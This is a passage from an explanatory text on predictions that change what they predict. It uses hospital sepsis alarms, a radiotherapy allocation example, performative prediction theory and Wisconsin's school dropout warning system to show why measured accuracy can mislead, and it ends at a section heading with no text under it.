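Exploration becomes hard to justify once the results can no longer change a decision. Without provisional updates, Eva would have tested over half of the travellers from a country with a rate of 0.54 per 1,000, sending many people into isolation to learn what a few hundred tests could show. Exploration is also unfair if the same group keeps bearing the burden while others benefit. The size and permanence of the possible harm matter most. A tourist can be compensated for a lost day of holiday, but nothing can compensate a patient for death from an experimental dose, so doctors can't try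 some policies on patients at random, however much they would learn.

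## Hospital risk scores that change what they predict

Doctors use hospital risk scores to prevent the outcome the scores predict, whereas Eva's choice of whom to test at the Greek border had no effect on whether a traveller was already infected. If a score warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors respond in time, the patient recovers, and the hospital's records show a warning but no deterioration. The hospital learns what happened to every patient, but it can't observe what would have happened without the warning.

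### Correct alarms that count as false

Suppose an alarm for a dangerous complication goes off for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would develop the complication, and so would 10 of the other 900. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Nobody acts on the alarm | Doctors treat all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by the complication | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
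| Complications preceded by an alarm | 40 of 50 | 10 of 20 |
| Patients without an alarm who stayed well | 890 of 900 | 890 of 900 |

The alarm goes off for the same patients in both columns, but its *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms followed by a complication, falls from 40 percent to 10, and its *sensitivity*, the share of complications it flags, falls from 80 percent to 50. If the treatment always worked, every correct alarm would be counted as false. This effect is called the *treatment paradox*.

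Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect with a published model and real patient records. They simulated treating some of the patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, with the treatment preventing some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured accuracy dropped sharply as the simulated treatments became more common and more effective, although its predictions did not change. A hospital that relied on measured accuracy alone might therefore stop using a model that was helping doctors prevent bad outcomes.

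Retraining on the new records could be worse. In the example, only 10 percent of patients with the warning signs now have complications, so a retrained model would rate them as fairly safe. If doctors then stopped treating them, the complication rate would go back up to 40 percent.

### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, so hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis alarm from Epic, a company that makes electronic health records. The alarm recalculates each patient's risk every 15 or 20 minutes, and doctors decide on treatment.

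Sepsis alarms can also look more accurate than they are, because researchers label cases by applying a rule to the records, and that rule depends partly on treatment. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 rule, a patient counts as septic only if there are signs of organ failure and doctors have both ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics can therefore create the label that makes it look correct. A septic patient whom nobody treats doesn't count as a case. This bias works in the opposite direction to the treatment paradox, in which an alarm looks less accurate than it is because treatment prevents organ failure.

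Timing matters too, because an alarm is of little use if doctors already suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

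| Predictions included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. About 4.9 percent of all patients developed sepsis, so the model's early warnings picked out septic patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected the doctors' own suspicions, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that hospitals using the model in other ways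 had reported benefits to patients.

The second version, which Epic released in 2022, does much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they used only predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis. Correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that point, depending on the health system.

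The alarms were live during this study, so they could have influenced the labels. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy figures, but found the share of patients with sepsis stayed the same after the hospitals switched versions. That is reassuring, but the share could also stay the same if the new alarm merely prompted cultures and antibiotics for different patients.

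A silent test avoids the problem because nobody treating the patients sees the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version this way during 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It didn't fall when they left out predictions made after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they left out those made after the first lactate order. The second version therefore seems to detect a good deal of sepsis before doctors act, although some of its apparent skill still comes from predictions made after they have begun to investigate.

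The measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The second figure is closer to what a nurse needs when deciding whether to act on the current score, because the first measures how well the model picks out patients who will develop sepsis at some point in their stay. At the alarm setting that Wong and colleagues used, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

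### Whether the alarms save lives

An accurate alarm does not help patients if staff ignore it or would have acted just as quickly without it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare patient outcomes with and without the alarm.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect on deaths of COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm they introduced in two San Diego emergency departments. In the five months after its launch, 9.5 percent of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the previous two years predicted that 11.4 percent would have died without the alarm, a difference of about 22 lives. But the actual death rate in those two years was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen.

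The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a clear improvement. It also counted deaths only among patients labelled as septic. If the alarm led doctors to culture and treat milder cases, the death rate in this group would fall even if the alarm prevented no deaths. However, patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis before and after the launch, and they got antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to the alarm by notifying a doctor.

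Boussina and colleagues also describe earlier studies. A randomised trial of 142 patients found fewer deaths with a machine-learning alarm. At five hospitals that used an alarm called TREWS, mortality was lower among patients whose alerts a clinician had confirmed, but this study wasn't randomised, and those patients may have differed in other ways. A small randomised project at one centre found that patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff used Epic's score. This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results from Michigan. A doctor who has ordered a lactate test may still take hours to order antibiotics, and an alarm in the meantime could prompt the doctor to order them sooner, even though it adds no new information.

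The largest trial randomised wards instead of patients. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, and its alarm used a simple bedside score. According to the trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the software calculated alerts on every ward from the start but hid them from staff. Every two months, the alerts became visible on five more wards, chosen at random. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days were lower when staff could see the alerts. This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The researchers counted deaths among all ward patients, so a change in who was labelled as having sepsis could not have produced the result.

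The alerts may also have done some harm. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists possible overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. Some of this harm probably fell on patients who never had sepsis, whom the San Diego study didn't examine.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

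Sepsis alarms direct treatment to the patients at highest risk. Doctors sometimes instead reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that in such cases a model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result.

In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because those tumours are more deadly, even though they also respond better to radiotherapy.

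Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and the hospital used to treat them all. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 percent would survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 percent would survive six months with treatment and 20 percent without it.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow tumours |
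|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: survivors of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast tumours: survivors of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Overall survival | 55% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors whom the model placed in the better group, and the share of deaths it placed in the worse one. Before the change, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 90 deaths were from fast ones, which gives

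$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{70}{110} + \tfrac{60}{90}\right) \approx 0.65.$$

Afterwards, the shares are 70 of 90 and 80 of 110, and the average is about 0.75. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die and the gap between the groups widens, which makes survivors easier to tell from those who die. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved in use.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that, in their setting, a model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't hurt any group and doctors give it only to the patients with the best predicted outcomes. This is true regardless of how accurate the model was on past data. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also occurred with moderate treatment effects, even when the effect was similar in both groups.

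A falling AUC can likewise be good or bad news. To interpret it, one has to know whom the hospital treated before and whom the new policy favours:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
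| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the last row. The first row includes the treatment paradox, in which a new treatment that works for high-risk patients brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's and lowers the AUC.

The table applies only when there is one treatment, one outcome with two possible values, and one characteristic that divides patients into two groups. Doctors must have treated either everybody or nobody before the model was introduced, the mix of patients must stay the same, and outcomes may change only through the model's effect on treatment. Sepsis alarms don't meet these conditions, because doctors were already treating many of the patients the alarm flags. A hospital therefore can't use the table to decide whether its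 sepsis alarm is saving lives, but the table does show that a higher AUC after deployment isn't always a good sign.

### Calibration before and after

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival, 40 percent survive. Checking calibration would expose the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent now survive. But if the hospital makes the usual fix of updating the model to predict 20 percent, the model will be calibrated again and patients will keep dying for lack of treatment.

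Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more surprising result about calibration. If a model is calibrated both on past data and after deployment, using it did not change the outcome in either group. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be 1 if doctors used to treat group $x$ and 0 if they did not, let $\pi_f(x)$ be the same for the new policy, and let $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ be the probabilities of the outcome with and without treatment. The change in the outcome rate is

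$$\big(\pi_f(x) - \pi_0(x)\big)\,\big(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\big).$$

The model's prediction for the group hasn't changed, so it can match the observed rate both times only if doctors treat the group as before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome in that group.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. I think this goes too far, because the proof covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the hospital had used the same predictions to treat only the fast tumours, overall survival would have stayed at 55 percent, and the model would have been calibrated before and after deployment. But 100 patients with slow tumours would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not affect their survival. The proof also depends on there being only two groups, with different predictions. If many kinds of patient share one predicted risk,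 harm to some and benefit to others could cancel out in the average.

### Stable and optimal models

The theory of performative prediction covers predictions that change what they predict, in medicine and elsewhere. After a concert, for example, a navigation app may send so many drivers down the route it predicts will be fastest that the route becomes the slowest.

In the notation that Kehrenberg and colleagues use, $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The function $\mathcal{D}$ is called the *distribution map*. In the radiotherapy example, it takes a model that leads doctors to withhold treatment from fast tumours and returns records in which 20 percent of those patients survive. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $z$, there are two natural definitions of a good model. A model is *performatively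 stable* if no other model would fit the data it produces better:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if its own loss on the data it produces is as low as any model can achieve:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Unlike the first definition, the second contains $\theta$ twice, so the optimal model can lower its loss by changing the data as well as by fitting it.

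For example, suppose doctors give less care to patients they expect to die, so a patient's actual risk of death is 10 percent plus 0.8 times the predicted risk. The model gives every patient the same prediction, and the loss is the Brier score.

| Predicted risk of death | Actual risk | Average Brier score | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | Optimal |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Stable |
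| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | Optimal |

A hospital that keeps retraining its model will approach the stable one. If it starts by predicting a 20 percent risk of death, 26 percent of patients die, so it next predicts 26 percent, and about 31 percent die. The predictions settle at 50 percent, which is exactly right on average but doesn't distinguish the patients who will die from those who will survive. The two optimal models have less than half the stable model's error because nearly all patients have the same outcome under each. One leads to most patients surviving and the other to most dying, but their Brier scores are the same.

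In the radiotherapy example, the lowest error is possible only under the harmful policy. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted survival is above 50 percent. A model that predicts 70 percent survival for slow tumours and 20 percent for fast ones is stable, because doctors then leave the fast tumours untreated and 20 percent of those patients survive. Its average Brier score is 0.185. To get the fast tumours treated, a model would have to predict more than 50 percent survival for them when the true figure with treatment is 40 percent, and its average score could be no lower than 0.23. The stable model is therefore also optimal, even though 20 more patients in every 200 die than if the fast tumours were treated. An outcome with a 20 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 40 percent chance, so minimising prediction error can lead to worse outcomes for patients.

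In practice, stable models are easier to find than optimal ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss and the population's response are sufficiently well behaved. Checking whether a model is stable only requires deploying it and seeing whether retraining changes it. Confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how the population would respond to every other model, including those never deployed.

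A hospital that deploys a model gets more than bandit feedback, because it sees the resulting data as well as the model's loss. If fewer patients survive, it can choose a different model for that reason. The theory also allows this if the loss measures deaths instead of prediction errors, but the hospital still has to work out whether the model caused the drop in survival.

### How to tell what the model did

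The most direct method is to randomise the deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show 45 percent survival with the model and 55 percent without it, regardless of the model's AUC. Trials need many patients, though. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one estimated in San Diego (9.5 percent mortality against 11.4) at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a trial would need about 4,100 septic patients in each group. Randomising whole wards would require more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The hospital may also replace the model before the results arrive.

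A second remedy is to predict the patient's risk under a stated treatment. The model would give fast tumours 40 percent survival with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it, and slow tumours 70 percent either way. Doctors could then see who stands to benefit. The data for these predictions are hard to get. If the hospital has always treated everyone, its records contain no untreated patients, and the figure for survival without radiotherapy has to come from elsewhere. If doctors treated only some patients, they may have chosen them for reasons that aren't in the records, as judges do with defendants.

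The effect of a prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the patient's condition for a similar reason. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that a model normally gives patients with identical data identical predictions, so the records don't show how such a patient would have fared under a different one. They prove that the effect can be recovered in some cases, such as when the predictions contain some randomness or take only a few distinct values. An alarm has only two values, on and off. At Michigan, a score of 6 triggered the alarm. Patients who scored just below 6 were probably much like those who scored just above, but only the higher scores triggered it. Any such analysis requires the hospital to store the predictions along with the outcomes.

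A third option is for the hospital to withhold some alerts at random. It can then measure how accurate the alerts are when doctors don't act on them, and how much acting on them helps. But patients whose alerts are withheld may be harmed. In the opening example, 4 of every 10 flagged patients develop the complication if nobody acts and 1 of 10 does if doctors respond, so withholding 10 alerts would lead to about 3 more complications. Ansari and colleagues note that the ethical objection becomes stronger once staff rely on a model and its use becomes standard care.

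The objection is weaker before launch. Dutta and colleagues' silent test didn't take away an alarm that the hospitals were already using. The Saudi trial also used the period before each ward's launch, and every ward eventually got the alerts. If a hospital can't launch everywhere at once, choosing the order of wards at random adds little work and gives it a fair comparison.

The last approach is to leave the alarm on and correct its measured accuracy for treatment. Ansari and colleagues derive a formula for this. If $A$ is an alarm, $D$ is the bad outcome and $\Delta$ is the change in the overall rate of $D$ that the model causes, the positive predictive value without the model's influence is

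$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{\Delta}{P(A)}.$$

In the opening example, the observed value is 0.10, alarms go off for a tenth of patients, and the model prevents 30 complications per 1,000 patients, so $\Delta = -0.03$. The corrected value is $0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40$, which is the true value.

The hospital can't observe $\Delta$, so it must estimate it from how many more patients doctors now treat and how well the treatment works. If the hospital believes the treatment prevents 40 complications per 1,000 patients when it actually prevents 30, the corrected value will be 50 percent, and the alarm will look better than it is. The method worked well in simulations, where the assumptions held. It also assumes that each patient gets a single prediction and that doctors respond only to alarms, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis score that the software updates every 15 minutes.

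Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare several monitoring schemes of this kind for a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital. Some of the researchers work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. Each scheme tracks how the model performs under a specified treatment, using ordinary records or data from patients whose treatment was randomised. Average accuracy is easy to interpret, but tracking it may miss a failure that affects only one group. Checking that the model isn't overconfident for any group can detect problems sooner, but an alert may concern a very small group or a fault that was there from the start.

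Even a perfect correction measures only the model's accuracy. It can prevent a hospital from abandoning a useful alarm, but it doesn't show whether the treatment does more good than harm. Tracking patients' outcomes over time doesn't show this either, because death rates also change with the seasons, other reforms and the mix of patients.

### What regulators require after release

Official guidance on AI has emphasized accuracy more than outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues looked at FDA principles from 2021 and 2023 and a European Medicines Agency paper on AI. All of them recommend monitoring after release, but the FDA principles seem to focus mostly on predictive performance, and the European paper recommends monitoring only that.

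The binding rules for medical devices are broader. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices. These reports work best for visible malfunctions. In the radiotherapy example, when a patient with a fast-growing tumour dies within six months, as the model predicted, nobody has an obvious reason to file a report.

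The European Union's Medical Device Regulation comes closer to requiring manufacturers to check whether patients benefit. They must collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, and use the data to update their assessment of its benefits and risks. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a duty to monitor the performance of high-risk AI systems, but as of late 2026 this duty doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices. None of these general duties requires a manufacturer to compare patients whose doctors used the model with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

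*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of FDA-approved AI models for healthcare included a plan for surveillance after release, which is simpler than using a comparison group. Accurate predictions can bring no benefit, as with the dropout warnings that schools in Wisconsin used, and this can go unnoticed without a comparison group.

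## School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. About 6,000 pupils a year were dropping out of the state's public schools, according to Wisconsin DPI's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. Most left in the last two years of high school, but the signs typically appeared in the middle grades. The warnings were meant to help prevent pupils from dropping out, but schools had to wait years to learn whether those pupils graduated.

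Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied nearly a decade of the system's records. DEWS scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 using more than 40 variables, including test results, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, family income, race and sex, along with statistics about their schoolmates. The score ran from 0 to 100 and had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. DEWS labelled a pupil high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. It labelled about 11 percent of pupils high risk and 6 percent moderate.

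School staff saw the scores by logging on to a state website, and staff in about two-thirds of districts did so at least once a year. High school counsellors mainly used them to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* calls the system "a starting point for inquiry".

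A score from the start of eighth grade could not be checked against graduation until almost five years later. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was therefore trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. If a new model had a serious fault, four more year groups would get scores before the first graduation results came in. In October 2023, Wisconsin DPI stopped releasing scores and told districts it wanted to explore tools that better met school staff's needs.

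### How well the scores ranked pupils

Perdomo and colleagues had graduation results for about 215,000 pupils whom DEWS had scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and just under 70 percent of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, so DEWS ranked pupils fairly well.

The scores were much too low as probabilities of graduation, especially for white pupils. White pupils with a score of about 35 graduated about 80 percent of the time, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 60. A school that helped pupils in order, starting with the lowest scores, would therefore reach white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out. Successful help from schools could explain a few points of the error in the scores, but hardly the 45-point gap for white pupils.

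In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), one person objected to the label itself, saying that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance". A DPI spokesperson replied that the analysis was "math that reflects our systems" and that the state needed such tools because those systems were racist. The right remedy depends on whether the label helps or stigmatizes pupils. If it brings help, non-white pupils lose when their scores are too optimistic compared with white pupils' scores, but if it mainly brings stigma, they are better off without it.

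### Pupils on either side of the threshold

Perdomo and colleagues measured the label's effect with a *regression discontinuity design*, comparing pupils who only just received it with pupils who only just missed it. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled high risk and one at 78.6 moderate risk, although the two were nearly identical. If schools gave the first pupil more help and the help worked, pupils just below the cutoff should have graduated more often than those just above it. The researchers used pupils within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the website, and fitted a straight line on each side to allow for the small remaining difference in risk.

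| Comparison | Pupils | Estimated gain in graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk instead of moderate | 1,888 | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate risk instead of low | 2,746 | 2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be a considerable success, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no gain. So few pupils were near the threshold that only an estimate of about 7 points or more would have had an interval that excluded zero. When the researchers included everyone within two points of the threshold, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points, and the interval still included zero.

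The design also can't evaluate the whole system. A counsellor who read the scores and ignored the labels would treat pupils at 78.4 and 78.6 alike, so the comparison would show no effect even if the scores had helped both. It also doesn't cover pupils far below the cutoff, who were at the greatest risk of dropping out.

Randomised trials of similar systems have not settled the question. Perdomo and colleagues describe a one-year trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. Chronic absence fell slightly in schools with a warning system, but suspensions and low grades did not change. The trial was too short to measure the effect on most pupils' graduation.

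### What individual data added

The researchers then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about a pupil's school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes. They tested both models on about 40,000 pupils who were not in the training data, and looked at the 11 percent each model ranked as most likely to drop out. In the full model's group, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the school and district model's group.

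Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter for targeting help. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11 percent is about 7,150 pupils. If help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except where that chance is already close to 100 percent, then helping the pupils on either list would produce about 360 more graduates.

The argument depends on the gain being the same for both groups. Suppose instead that help enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. The full model's list contains about 2,790 such pupils and the other list about 2,290, so helping them would produce roughly 350 and 290 more on-time graduates, respectively. The study provides no evidence that the effect varies with risk, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule this out.

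Targeting by school and district is also cheaper and easier to explain, and it allows remedies, such as smaller classes, that can't be given to one pupil alone. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. The main drawback is that a struggling pupil in a successful district gets a low priority. About 10 percent of the test pupils had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating according to the full model but were outside the school and district model's high-risk group. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places that may differ greatly from Wisconsin socially and geographically, such as New York City.

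### Umbrellas and rain dances

Even a perfect list of future dropouts would not show whether tutoring helps them. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use two decisions about rain to explain the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing what would change it. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because she knows what umbrellas do and carrying one won't affect the weather. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs evidence that the dance causes rain.

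If $\pi$ is the payoff, $a$ the action and $y$ the outcome, the effect of doing a little more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{da} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{da}.$$

For the umbrella, $dy/da$ is zero and only the first term remains. Its size depends on whether it rains, so a forecast is enough. For the rain dance, the first term is just the cost of the dancers, and the decision depends on $dy/da$, which can't be learned from a rain forecast. Similarly, the decision to tutor students to prevent dropout depends on how much tutoring reduces dropout, which can't be learned from a dropout forecast.

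Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions resemble choosing whether to carry an umbrella. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which is largely wasted on a patient who dies within the year. They estimate that giving the riskiest 10 percent of these operations to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile ones among people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that 38,533 patients who would have lived past the year would have to wait, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. That comparison leaves out the patients who would get the operations instead, fewer of whom would die. Wang and colleagues' stronger objection is that patients with the same risk of death may gain very different amounts from a new knee, which a forecast of death doesn't measure.

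### Ranking by risk and ranking by gain

Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places and three groups of 100 pupils:

| Pupils | Graduate without tutoring | Graduate with tutoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often absent because they work nights | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Attend regularly but fail maths | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Do well | 97 | 98 | 1 |

If the school ranks pupils by risk, the night workers get all the places and 2 more pupils graduate. If it ranks them by expected gain, the places go to those failing maths and 15 more graduate. The risk predictions are exactly right in both cases. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pupil who appears almost certain to drop out because the family is about to move to another city, which tutoring will not prevent.

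Ranking by risk would work if tutoring kept the same share of likely dropouts in school in every group. If that share were one in five, the gains would be 12, 6 and 0.6, and the night workers should come first. A school therefore needs to know how the gain varies with risk.

A risk score estimates at best a pupil's chance of graduating without help, but the gain from help also depends on the chance with it. The school could estimate the gain by giving each of the first two groups 50 places and drawing lots for them. This would produce 8.5 more graduates on average, which is better than ranking by risk. But an estimated gain of 15 percentage points from 50 tutored and 50 untutored pupils has a standard error of about 8 points, so many schools would have to pool their results. If they tutored eighth-graders, they would have to wait almost five years to see who graduated.

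### Choosing the right kind of help

The students who work nights might gain a lot from money that let them quit their jobs. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues analyse this choice between kinds of help. In their model, a student's outcome depends on hidden conditions, and a planner can measure only a few things before acting.

In a hypothetical group of 1,600 college students, each student passes only if they have both enough time to study and the necessary background in maths. A quarter lack the time and, independently, a quarter lack the background. So 900 will pass, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only the maths background, and 100 lack both. Financial aid fixes the lack of time, and tutoring fixes the lack of background. Each student can get only one of the two, and either costs half as much as an additional pass is worth.

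| The college learns | Its best action | More passes | Cost, in passes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will fail | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who lacks time | Aid for those 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Who lacks only maths | Tutoring for those 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Even a perfect forecast of failure is worthless here, because tutoring all 700 students who were going to fail would rescue 300 at a cost of 350. Liu and colleagues quote an education researcher who said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." They prove that when all the conditions and outcomes are yes-or-no, predicting the outcome is the most valuable measurement for choosing an action only if a single action is decisive. This holds even though their planner already knows what each action does.

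The forecast becomes useful if counsellors follow it up by interviewing the 700 students to find out what each one lacks. Aid for 300 and tutoring for 300 would then produce 600 more passes at a cost of 300, before paying for the interviews, and the counsellors would not need to see the other 900. This is close to how the DPI wanted schools to use DEWS. Counsellors would need time for the interviews and effective help to offer, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that Wisconsin's schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act on the warnings. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students*, an interview study, likewise finds that Kleinberg and colleagues' framework leaves out the step from prediction to intervention.

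### Objections to predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 examples, and chose eight with serious consequences, including tools for bail, hiring, child protection and school dropout.

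The gap between prediction and intervention is the first of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise. They also object that developers predict a proxy, such as arrest instead of crime, and train models on people unlike those the models will score. They add that errors fall unevenly on different groups, that many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, that people can't effectively contest a score based on dozens of variables, and that some will change their behaviour just to improve their score. They argue that technical fixes won't remove these problems, because the problems arise from how developers build these systems. They conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify each use before critics have to prove harm.

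For Navigate, the dropout tool they examined, Wang and colleagues had concrete evidence for only two of their seven objections and partial or circumstantial evidence for the rest. DEWS is a counterexample to their claim about predictability, at least for ranking large groups. They also accept that systems that offer opportunities need less justification than systems that impose burdens. A student mistakenly offered tutoring loses an hour a week, while a defendant can spend months in jail because of a mistaken prediction at a bail hearing. Their demand for evidence is still reasonable for a dropout system, since counsellors who act on ineffective warnings have less time for other work.

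They suggest several alternatives, including a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard and a set of simple categories, like those US authorities used for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Age groups and occupations were cruder than individual risk scores, but people could see who came next and argue about whether the order was fair. Targeting by school and district would fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition, because it makes no decision about individuals, but it would still need evidence that the help works.

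### When prediction helps find the worst off

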